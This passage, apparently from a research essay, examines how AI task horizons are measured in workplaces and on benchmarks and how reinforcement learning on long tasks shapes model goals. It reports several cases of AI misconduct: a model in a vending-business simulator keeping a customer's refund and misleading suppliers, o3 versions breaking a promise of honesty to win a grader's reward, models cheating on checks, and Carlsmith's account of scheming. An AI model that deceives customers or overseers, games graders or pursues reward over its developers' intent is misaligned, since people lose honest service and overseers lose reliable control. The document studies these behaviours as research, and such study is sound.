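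This may be partly because a weak summary can go unnoticed, whereas faulty code breaks something, so a high success rate on work that is hard to check may reflect lenient checking. The types of work also differ in difficulty. Watching a training run for trouble is a narrower job than writing software that must fit into a large existing system. The low rate for building training and evaluation environments is more consistent with METR's results, since deciding what to test and how to score it takes judgment as well as programming.

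OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 8% to 65% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. That would be a very large shift in seven months, and OpenAI's earlier data suggest a shift toward harder tasks instead. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that researchers were giving agents more complex and longer-running work between January and August. Changes in delegation probably make the rise uncertain but don't explain most of it.

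### Naam's comparison of benchmarks and workplaces

Naam used the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. At 80% success, Naam puts the workplace horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The corresponding benchmark horizons are roughly six hours, 41 times as long as Google's figure, and nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

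The benchmark figures in this comparison are estimates. Naam derived them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, using a rule of thumb that a five-point increase corresponds to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. If that rule fails for the newest models, the estimated size of the gap will be wrong.

Naam also adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Such adjustments can matter a great deal at 80% success. If 15% of the tasks in a workplace were impossible, Claude Mythos Preview would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On the model's curve, that would cut its 80% horizon from four hours to one, but its 50% horizon only from 16 hours to about 11. Impossible tasks therefore lower the measured horizon much more at 80% than at 50%, even though the model's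 ability is unchanged.

The human times also differ. METR's testers come to each task with little background, like a new employee, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the project. Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, gaps of 33 and 41 times would shrink to about three and four times. At one doubling every four months, the remaining gap amounts to roughly eight months of progress.

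Naam also found that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted. The 50% horizon seems to have grown faster. Fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate it doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's benchmark. The calculation is crude because each curve has only two points, and the March figure lies outside the range of the data. But both findings could be true if agents improved at long tasks while unclear instructions and broken tools kept causing a similar share of short tasks to fail.

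Naam explains the gap by saying that benchmarks favour tasks with a definite right answer, while real work is messier. This agrees with the prediction about measurable objectives. However, missing background and unreliable tools would also slow down a capable person in their first week, so the gap can't all be due to how developers train AI.

### Other reasons for weak judgment

Models may do badly at judgment tasks because they have seen few examples. *How to game the METR plot* points out that AI companies can buy large numbers of cybersecurity and machine-learning problems to train on, and that METR's earlier task set relied heavily on them. Only 14 tasks in that set were in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. On this view, METR's chart rises so fast because it measures what companies already train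 for. There are far fewer examples of good and bad evaluation designs that include an expert's reasons.

Scarce data and unclear feedback are hard to separate. Companies can produce checkable problems in bulk partly because a program can mark the answers, whereas a person has to read and grade each evaluation design. If a company paid experts to grade ten thousand designs and a model trained on them then matched METR's staff, the obstacle would have been a shortage of data that money could fix. The model might instead learn only what those graders liked, which was Christiano's worry about ratings.

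Noisy human labels are a weaker explanation for why people do better than models. Suppose experts choose the better of two arguments 80% of the time. A person who is right 90% of the time will agree with the experts in 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and a model that is right 70% of the time will agree in 62%. The noise shrinks a real difference of 20 percentage points to 12, so it can't by itself explain why people do better. It could favour people if they shared the experts' mistakes, for instance because they had all studied in the same philosophy departments.

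In an AI laboratory, choosing what to investigate brings some of the slowest and least certain feedback, since a promising direction can take months to fail. OpenAI's staff rarely gave agents this kind of high-level planning between January and August, so the success rates give little evidence about it. Most researchers the company asked still thought they chose ideas better than the models did. One, who works on pre-training, was not at all sure this would remain true for long.

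## What reinforcement learning on longer tasks changes

Developers can prepare models for slow work such as research by letting each training episode run longer. Training can then reward an action for consequences that appear hours or weeks later, so developers rely less on proxies for those consequences. But the scores arrive later, so training can make fewer updates. In 2026 several research groups published ways to lessen this problem, either by lengthening tasks in stages or by finding useful feedback before the task ends.

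### Training on tasks that last hours

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce machine learning papers. The model reads a paper, writes code to repeat its experiments and runs them. One attempt can take more than 12 hours and produce more text than the model can read at once.

The training began with imitation. The researchers collected thousands of long attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and cut them into overlapping pieces short enough to train on. Each piece started with the task and the paper, so the model being trained always had the assignment in its input. After this stage, it worked on a paper for an average of 8.9 hours, up from 1.5.

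In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the researchers limited each attempt to two hours at first, then four, and finally six. Another model marked the code against a rubric listing what a faithful reproduction should contain, so unfinished work could still earn a partial score.

| Stage of training | Average score on 20 papers, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| General training only | 38.6 |
| After imitating long attempts | 55.9 |
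| After reinforcement learning with a 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| With a 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| With a 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation produced about 17 of the 24 points gained. The model that KLong imitated scored 69.8, so KLong was still catching up with it. Reinforcement learning added nearly 7 points, but each stage built on the one before, so the extra training may have helped as much as the longer limits. The skill carried over only weakly to other work. After reinforcement learning, the model completed 314 of 500 software repairs, up from 304, and 8 of 48 difficult command-line tasks, up from 7.

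If every update had to wait for a new batch of six-hour attempts, a ninety-day run would allow 360 updates, and R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would take about seven years. *KLong* describes software that saves some time by starting new attempts while the judge is still marking the old ones. The software also carries unfinished attempts over into the next round.

Even with the longest limit, the model's reward depended on the first six hours of a task that can take twelve. Some of its persistence came from the software around it, because the researchers disabled the command for ending a task early.

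The rubric makes a long task quick to mark, but it measures how well the code matches a known paper, not whether the research was worth doing, which other scientists may take years to decide. Those judgments did affect the training, because the researchers selected papers partly for their impact, but the model got no extra reward for understanding why a paper had been influential.

The leading AI companies publish little about the length of their training episodes, so it is hard to tell how typical six hours is. They may not need many long episodes. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes an imagined future model that can work alone for weeks, although only a tiny part of its training used week-long tasks. The model learned mostly from short puzzles and programming problems and applied those skills to longer work, much as Ngo expected.

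### Finding feedback before the end

An outcome reward gives nothing to an attempt that solves nine parts of a problem and fails at the tenth. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, give credit for the nine parts. They start with one worked solution to each problem and pick out its intermediate results, such as a lemma in a proof. They then divide the model's attempt into segments and count how many of those results it has reached by the end of each one. The reward for segment k is the increase in the count, m:

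reward = mₖ − mₖ₋₁

If the worked solution has ten intermediate results, and an attempt has reached three after one segment and five after two, the second segment earns a reward of 2, even if the attempt later fails. A model that finds the answer by a different route gets credit for all ten, so copying the worked solution earns no extra reward. Fu and colleagues proved that the best strategy under this reward is also the best under an outcome reward, if some strategy reaches the answer almost every time.

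The advantage of rewarding each segment over rewarding only the outcome should grow with the length of the task. Suppose a model that has reached all the earlier intermediate results reaches the next one 90% of the time. With an outcome reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of each update is proportional to 0.9 raised to the power n/2, where n is the number of results. Going from 20 results to 100 makes this ratio about 68 times smaller. With segment rewards, Fu and colleagues' lower limit on the ratio falls by only about a third.

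One experiment used artificial mathematics problems with different numbers of steps between the given information and the answer. The table shows how often a small model succeeded after the same amount of training.

| Steps to the answer | Before training | Outcome reward | Reward for each segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13% | 68% | 65% |
| 16 | 6% | 8% | 42% |
| 24 | 6% | 9% | 19% |

The method made a large difference on longer problems but little on short ones. On real competition mathematics, a model trained with segment rewards did slightly better than one trained with outcome rewards in one competition (37.9% against 35.4%) and slightly worse in another (53.5% against 56.0%).

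Fu and colleagues also found that allowing longer attempts during training can make a model less patient. They trained two copies of a model on problems that the original had failed in all 16 tries, one with a limit of 4,000 tokens and the other with 8,000. When both copies later had 16,000 tokens, the one trained with the shorter limit did better. One hypothesis is that with 8,000 tokens, the model could sometimes reach an answer in time, so it learned to guess early and stop. With 4,000, it never finished, so it could earn rewards only by making progress. This gives a reason to doubt that raising a time limit will always encourage longer thinking.

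Jiang and colleagues, who showed how GRPO's baseline goes wrong in long tasks, propose using hindsight to judge individual actions. They collect actions from successful attempts and use another model to place actions with similar meanings close together, such as the searches "founder of Merton College" and "who founded Merton College?" An action earns more credit if it is close to actions that led to success, even when its own attempt failed. Training then combines this credit with the usual outcome reward.

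A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored an average of 44.1 on seven sets of questions that required searching for information, compared with 39.5 when trained with GRPO. In a text game about crafting objects, the success rate was 93% with this method and 87% with GRPO. The extra calculation added less than 1% to the training time.

One version of the method takes its successful actions from a fixed set of old attempts. When Jiang and colleagues removed the outcome reward and trained a smaller model on the hindsight credit alone, it did almost as well. They suggest using this where evaluating outcomes takes many resources, and it could also apply to goals with long delays. A developer could collect lesson plans from classes whose pupils did well years later and reward a new tutor for similar choices. But like any training on old results, this would give little credit to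 new ideas and wouldn't show what caused a success.

Learned predictions of success are also less reliable for early actions. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a standard critic could tell which of two actions was more likely to lead to success. Its accuracy fell the further the action was from the end of the task, and was little better than chance for the earliest actions. The tasks were text games and simulated shopping trips, which are far shorter than a childhood.

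Their remedy is to train the critic to predict the probability of success directly and to give actions credit for raising it. The method also checks the predictions against what happened and ignores them if they are no better than a constant guess. If 30% of attempts succeed, for instance, always predicting 30% gives an average squared error of 0.21, so the critic's predictions are used only if their error is lower. The method raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points. A developer could apply the same check to predictions about children, but only after enough of them had grown up.

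Developers can also put feedback into the task itself. In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) gave models occasional hints during training, first about what to do next and later about how the task was going. The hints raised average scores by 2.8 percentage points in tests without hints. But some models became more likely to continue when they should have stopped to ask a question. One model's success rate fell from 41% to 34% on tasks where the user had left out essential information. Yuan and colleagues suspect the hints had made models follow whatever cues they received too readily.

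Of these methods, only the staged time limits make training wait longer for an outcome. The others help a model learn from the early part of an attempt, and they require some existing knowledge about success. Parents have something like Fu and colleagues' intermediate results, because health workers check whether a baby can sit up, walk and talk by certain ages. These milestones are useful, but a child can reach all of them and still grow up frightened of its parents.

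### Learning from people who use the product

A company can also train on the reactions of its users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described in September 2025 how it does this for a model that suggests the next edit to a programmer. In the company's example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, while making no suggestion earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

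0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting enough reactions for the next update took up to two hours.

This training on real people lets the reward reflect what they do with the model's work. But the programmer decides within seconds whether to accept the code, and the company spends the rest of the two hours releasing the model and gathering data. If the accepted code causes a fault next year, the reward will not reflect it. The company could wait a week to see whether programmers keep the code, but by then it would have missed more than 80 updates.

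### A year of business in a simulator

Simulators can quickly score how a model's decisions play out over a long period. Vending-Bench 2, a test made by the company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a vending-machine business to run for a simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and pay a daily fee. Its score is the money in its bank account at the end.

In the original version of the test, released in 2025, some runs by even the better models collapsed after the model misread a delivery date or forgot an order. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished the newer version with an average final balance of about $8,000, a record at the time. It had kept track of its stock and suppliers for a simulated year, which takes a kind of patience. It also promised a customer a refund but kept the money, and it misled suppliers to get better prices. Andon Labs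 had instructed the model to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance.

The unpaid refund shows how a simulator's design decides what counts as a consequence. Suppose the refund was worth $3.50, and that in a real town one cheated customer in fifty would complain widely enough to cost the business $300 in sales. The expected cost of cheating is then $6, so an owner who cared only about money would pay the refund. If the simulator doesn't include gossip, keeping the $3.50 is the better choice. A model trained in it could learn that cheating is profitable. Simulating ten years instead of one wouldn't correct this, because the model would meet more customers but still lose no sales by cheating them.

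The makers could add gossip, then lawsuits and the feelings of the owner's family. For each addition, they need some knowledge of how the real consequence works. This is feasible for sales and stock because companies have plenty of records of them.

Computers are already fast enough to simulate a childhood, but we don't know enough about how children develop to do it accurately. If a simulated business year takes six hours, a twenty-year childhood at the same speed would take five days. But the program would have to respond to twenty years of parenting as a real child would. If the simulated child became happy whenever its parents followed current expert advice, an AI trained on the simulation would learn to follow that advice, including any part that is wrong.

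### Whether a goal can outlast the episode

Longer episodes and simulators change what a model can do, and they may also change what it tries to achieve. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considers when training might produce a goal that extends beyond the end of the episode. His main concern is *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. An AI has little reason to do this unless it cares about what happens after the episode ends. But such a goal could also be a good one. Someone who wants a child to flourish in twenty years, for example, has a goal that extends beyond any practical training episode.

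Carlsmith distinguishes training on long episodes from using short episodes to produce an AI with long-term aims. For long episodes, Carlsmith imagines a reward that depends on an action's consequences a month later. Training would then penalise a model that ignored those consequences, but anything after the month would still have no effect on the reward, just as anything after five minutes has no effect in a five-minute episode. Training would also make the model less likely to give up reward within the month for the sake of something later.

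Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained on them would get more practice thinking about the future and learn more about how actions turn out, which could make it easier for a distant goal to form. Carlsmith also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a year is more likely than one trained on five minutes to end up caring about the indefinite future, but he could not find a good justification for it. The argument that "care about everything" is a simpler rule than "care about the next month" would also apply to a model trained on five minutes.

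The second approach is for goals that take too long to train on directly, such as a company's profit over the next year. Carlsmith suggests that the developer could judge whether what the model does today will raise next year's profit, and reward the model straight away if so. The developer would hope that the model comes to care about the profit itself.

The model might learn to care about the developer's judgment instead. Carlsmith compares it to an employee whose manager is very good at telling whether today's work will lead to long-term profit. If the manager is hard to fool, an employee who sincerely wants the company to do well may get reviews as good as those of an employee who thinks only about reviews. The sincere employee may even get better ones, because they spend no time studying the manager. If the manager is easy to impress, the employee who thinks only about reviews has the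 advantage.

Even if the model acquires a long-term goal, it may be the wrong one. A developer may be able to predict that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also harm other people. A reward based on the actual results after three years could distinguish harmful plans from harmless ones, if someone measured the harm. Carlsmith argues that a reward based on forecasts is noisier, so more long-term goals would earn the same score.

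This is a serious problem for the hope that judged foresight could serve delayed human goals. A reward much like MONA's might produce a model that plans far ahead toward a goal the overseer never chose, and the training scores may not show this.

Developers still have strong reasons to try, because companies want results that take a year or more. Carlsmith notes that ordinary safety training already aims at distant outcomes. If a user asks for help with a bomb, a company wants the model to refuse even if the bomb would not go off for ten years. This case is easy because a rater can recognise a refusal at once. Most help with a distant goal is harder to recognise and is seldom covered by a simple rule such as "refuse".

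An AI may be able to help with a long-term goal without having one itself. In Carlsmith's example, someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. The AI's only goal is to earn reward for suggesting the next step. If the person can recognise a good step, the AI's best way to earn reward is to suggest steps that lead to the billion dollars. The person then checks the results and asks for another step.

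The arrangement works only as well as the person's judgment. Carlsmith observes that if the AI can talk people into rewarding bad plans, they will get plans that look good and don't work. For someone who wants advice about a child or a career, this is a more likely danger than an AI with secret ambitions, though it may be less frightening. A parent can often recognise cruelty or carelessness in a suggestion, but it is much harder to tell which of two kind and careful suggestions will turn out better in fifteen years.

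### Evidence about what models pursue

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what earns reward can behave identically as long as the two goals agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them by training two copies of the same model further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while the company's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the model is trying to earn reward, the copies should behave differently, each doing what the grader in its own documents rewards.

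The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
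|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model was far more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar upward trend, on average, across 14 programming tests in which the grader and another authority were said to prefer different styles of code. When the documents described users and developers with conflicting preferences and didn't mention the grader, the model's behaviour changed much less over the run. So continued training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just more obedient to whatever it had read.

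The size of the effect varied between tests, and the documents may have affected the model in other ways. In the earlier version of o3, both sets of documents greatly reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they made the model think more about honesty. The result also may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

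How varied the training is may help explain when reward-seeking appears. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy.

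A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model can solve each type of task either with a trick that works only for that type or by asking itself what the grader wants, which works for every type. At the start, it is 100 times as likely to use the trick as to ask what the grader wants. Training consists of 1,000 updates, each of which makes whatever works on the current task 1% more likely relative to everything else the model might do.

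If every update uses the same type of task, the trick and the general strategy both grow about 21,000-fold, and the trick stays 100 times as likely as the general strategy. If the updates are spread over ten types, each trick gets only 100 updates and grows 2.7-fold, while the general strategy still grows 21,000-fold and ends up about 77 times as likely as any of the tricks. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful model, in which enough variety in the tasks can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

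"Do what the user asked" also works across many tasks, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over honest helpfulness. Training favours reward-seeking when the grader rewards something the user did not want. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a small piece of evidence about how such differences matter. It tracked three patterns of activity inside a model during training on school mathematics. The direction in which training changed each pattern was associated with whether the pattern went with correct answers at the start, but the size and course of the change could differ between patterns.

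Human experience is a reason for caution about all of this. Fast reward learning shapes much of what people do, but as Kokotajlo notes, they rarely end up pursuing reward itself. Drug addiction is perhaps the closest case. People more often pursue things that came with reward, such as friendship or skill. A model could likewise come to value finishing tasks or writing tidy code without caring about its score.

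Developers also seem to have reduced the most obvious symptom, cheating to pass a check. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan tested current models and found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and two of Anthropic's latest models 4.1%, while models from several other companies had rates above 10%. A low rate is good for users, but the test can't show why the models cheat less, because a model that cares about its grader would also stop cheating if it expected the grader to notice.

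For human goals with long delays, the important cases are those with no grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that when nobody is scoring a reward-seeking model, nothing ties its behaviour to its developers' intentions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more hopeful result from an experiment at Anthropic, in which researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other tasks that looked graded, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as the ordinary version. It misbehaved on ethical questions only when the researchers presented them as graded tests.

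This suggests that a model can keep the motives it learned earlier and act on them when it sees no sign of a grader. A parent asking for advice might then get the model's better behavior. But if a company later started grading such conversations to improve the advice, the model might treat the parent's question as another test.

None of these experiments varied the length of the episode. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later points in one run, and van der Weij and colleagues' prediction is about variety. Longer tasks might encourage reward-seeking indirectly by adding variety, because a model meets more kinds of situation in six hours than in six minutes. They might also train a model to give more weight to later results. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists reinforcement learning on longer tasks among the trends whose effects on behaviour Apollo Research wants to study.

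Researchers could test Carlsmith's suspicion about long episodes directly by training copies of one model on the same tasks with different time limits, such as ten minutes, one hour and six hours, and giving each copy the same number of updates. They could then offer every copy a choice between a higher score when the time runs out and a better result a week later. If the copies with longer limits chose the later result more often, that would support the suspicion. Researchers would also have to vary whether the later result was easy to count, because otherwise the test would measure only patience.

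### One year's revenue and a founder's purpose

Imagine a woman who founds a college so that students from poor families can study there. To help run it, she hires an AI agent that was trained by its developer to maximise one year's revenue. The agent has to decide whether to close some courses for a year while the teachers retrain. Closing them would cut revenue by £1 million in the first year and raise it by £250,000 in every later year. The agent also has to decide whether to fill the college's 50 free places with students who can pay £10,000 a year.

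| Period over which the agent counts revenue | Effect of retraining the teachers | Effect of ending the free places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −£1 million | +£0.5 million |
| 5 years | £0 | +£2.5 million |
| 10 years | +£1.25 million | +£5 million |
| 20 years | +£3.75 million | +£10 million |

The founder wants to retrain the teachers and keep the free places. An agent rewarded for one year's revenue would do neither. If the developer extends the period to ten years, the agent would retrain the teachers, because better teaching eventually brings in more money. But it would also have ten times as much to gain from ending the free places, which matter most to the founder.

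Longer training can therefore correct the common and damaging mistakes that come from impatience. A college that never trains its teachers, for example, will serve poor students badly too. The founder has good reason to prefer the ten-year agent if she keeps the decision about free places for herself, but she should not expect it to adopt her purpose just because it looks further ahead.

The developer could add the purpose to the reward, for example by valuing each free place at £15,000. The agent would then keep all 50. It might also fill them with students whose families have little income on paper but plenty of money elsewhere, since those students need less support and are less likely to leave. The developer could add a penalty for that. As with the refund in the simulator, each correction requires someone to notice what the reward has left out.

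The founder can notice this because she didn't start with a formula. After ten years she may find that free tuition isn't enough, because many of the students she hoped to help stay away to look after children or sick parents. She might then spend the money on evening classes and a nursery, even though this reduces the number of free places. The college would be doing worse by the original measure, but she would think it was doing better because she had learned something about what she wanted it to be.

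This comparison is generous to people, since many founders care about money or fame, and trustees who inherit a college often watch its income more closely than its purpose. It may also be unfair to AI. A model that has read about thousands of colleges could understand the founder's aim from a short conversation, and if training has taught it to follow instructions in the way Ngo hopes, it might suggest the nursery before she thinks of it. But training on revenue would not have taught it to do this, and enough of that training might weaken the habit.

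The founder will also retire one day. Her successors could keep checking whether the college still helps the people she had in mind, and change the agent's reward if it doesn't. If they stop checking, the agent will keep pursuing the last version of the reward, perhaps for decades and with great skill.
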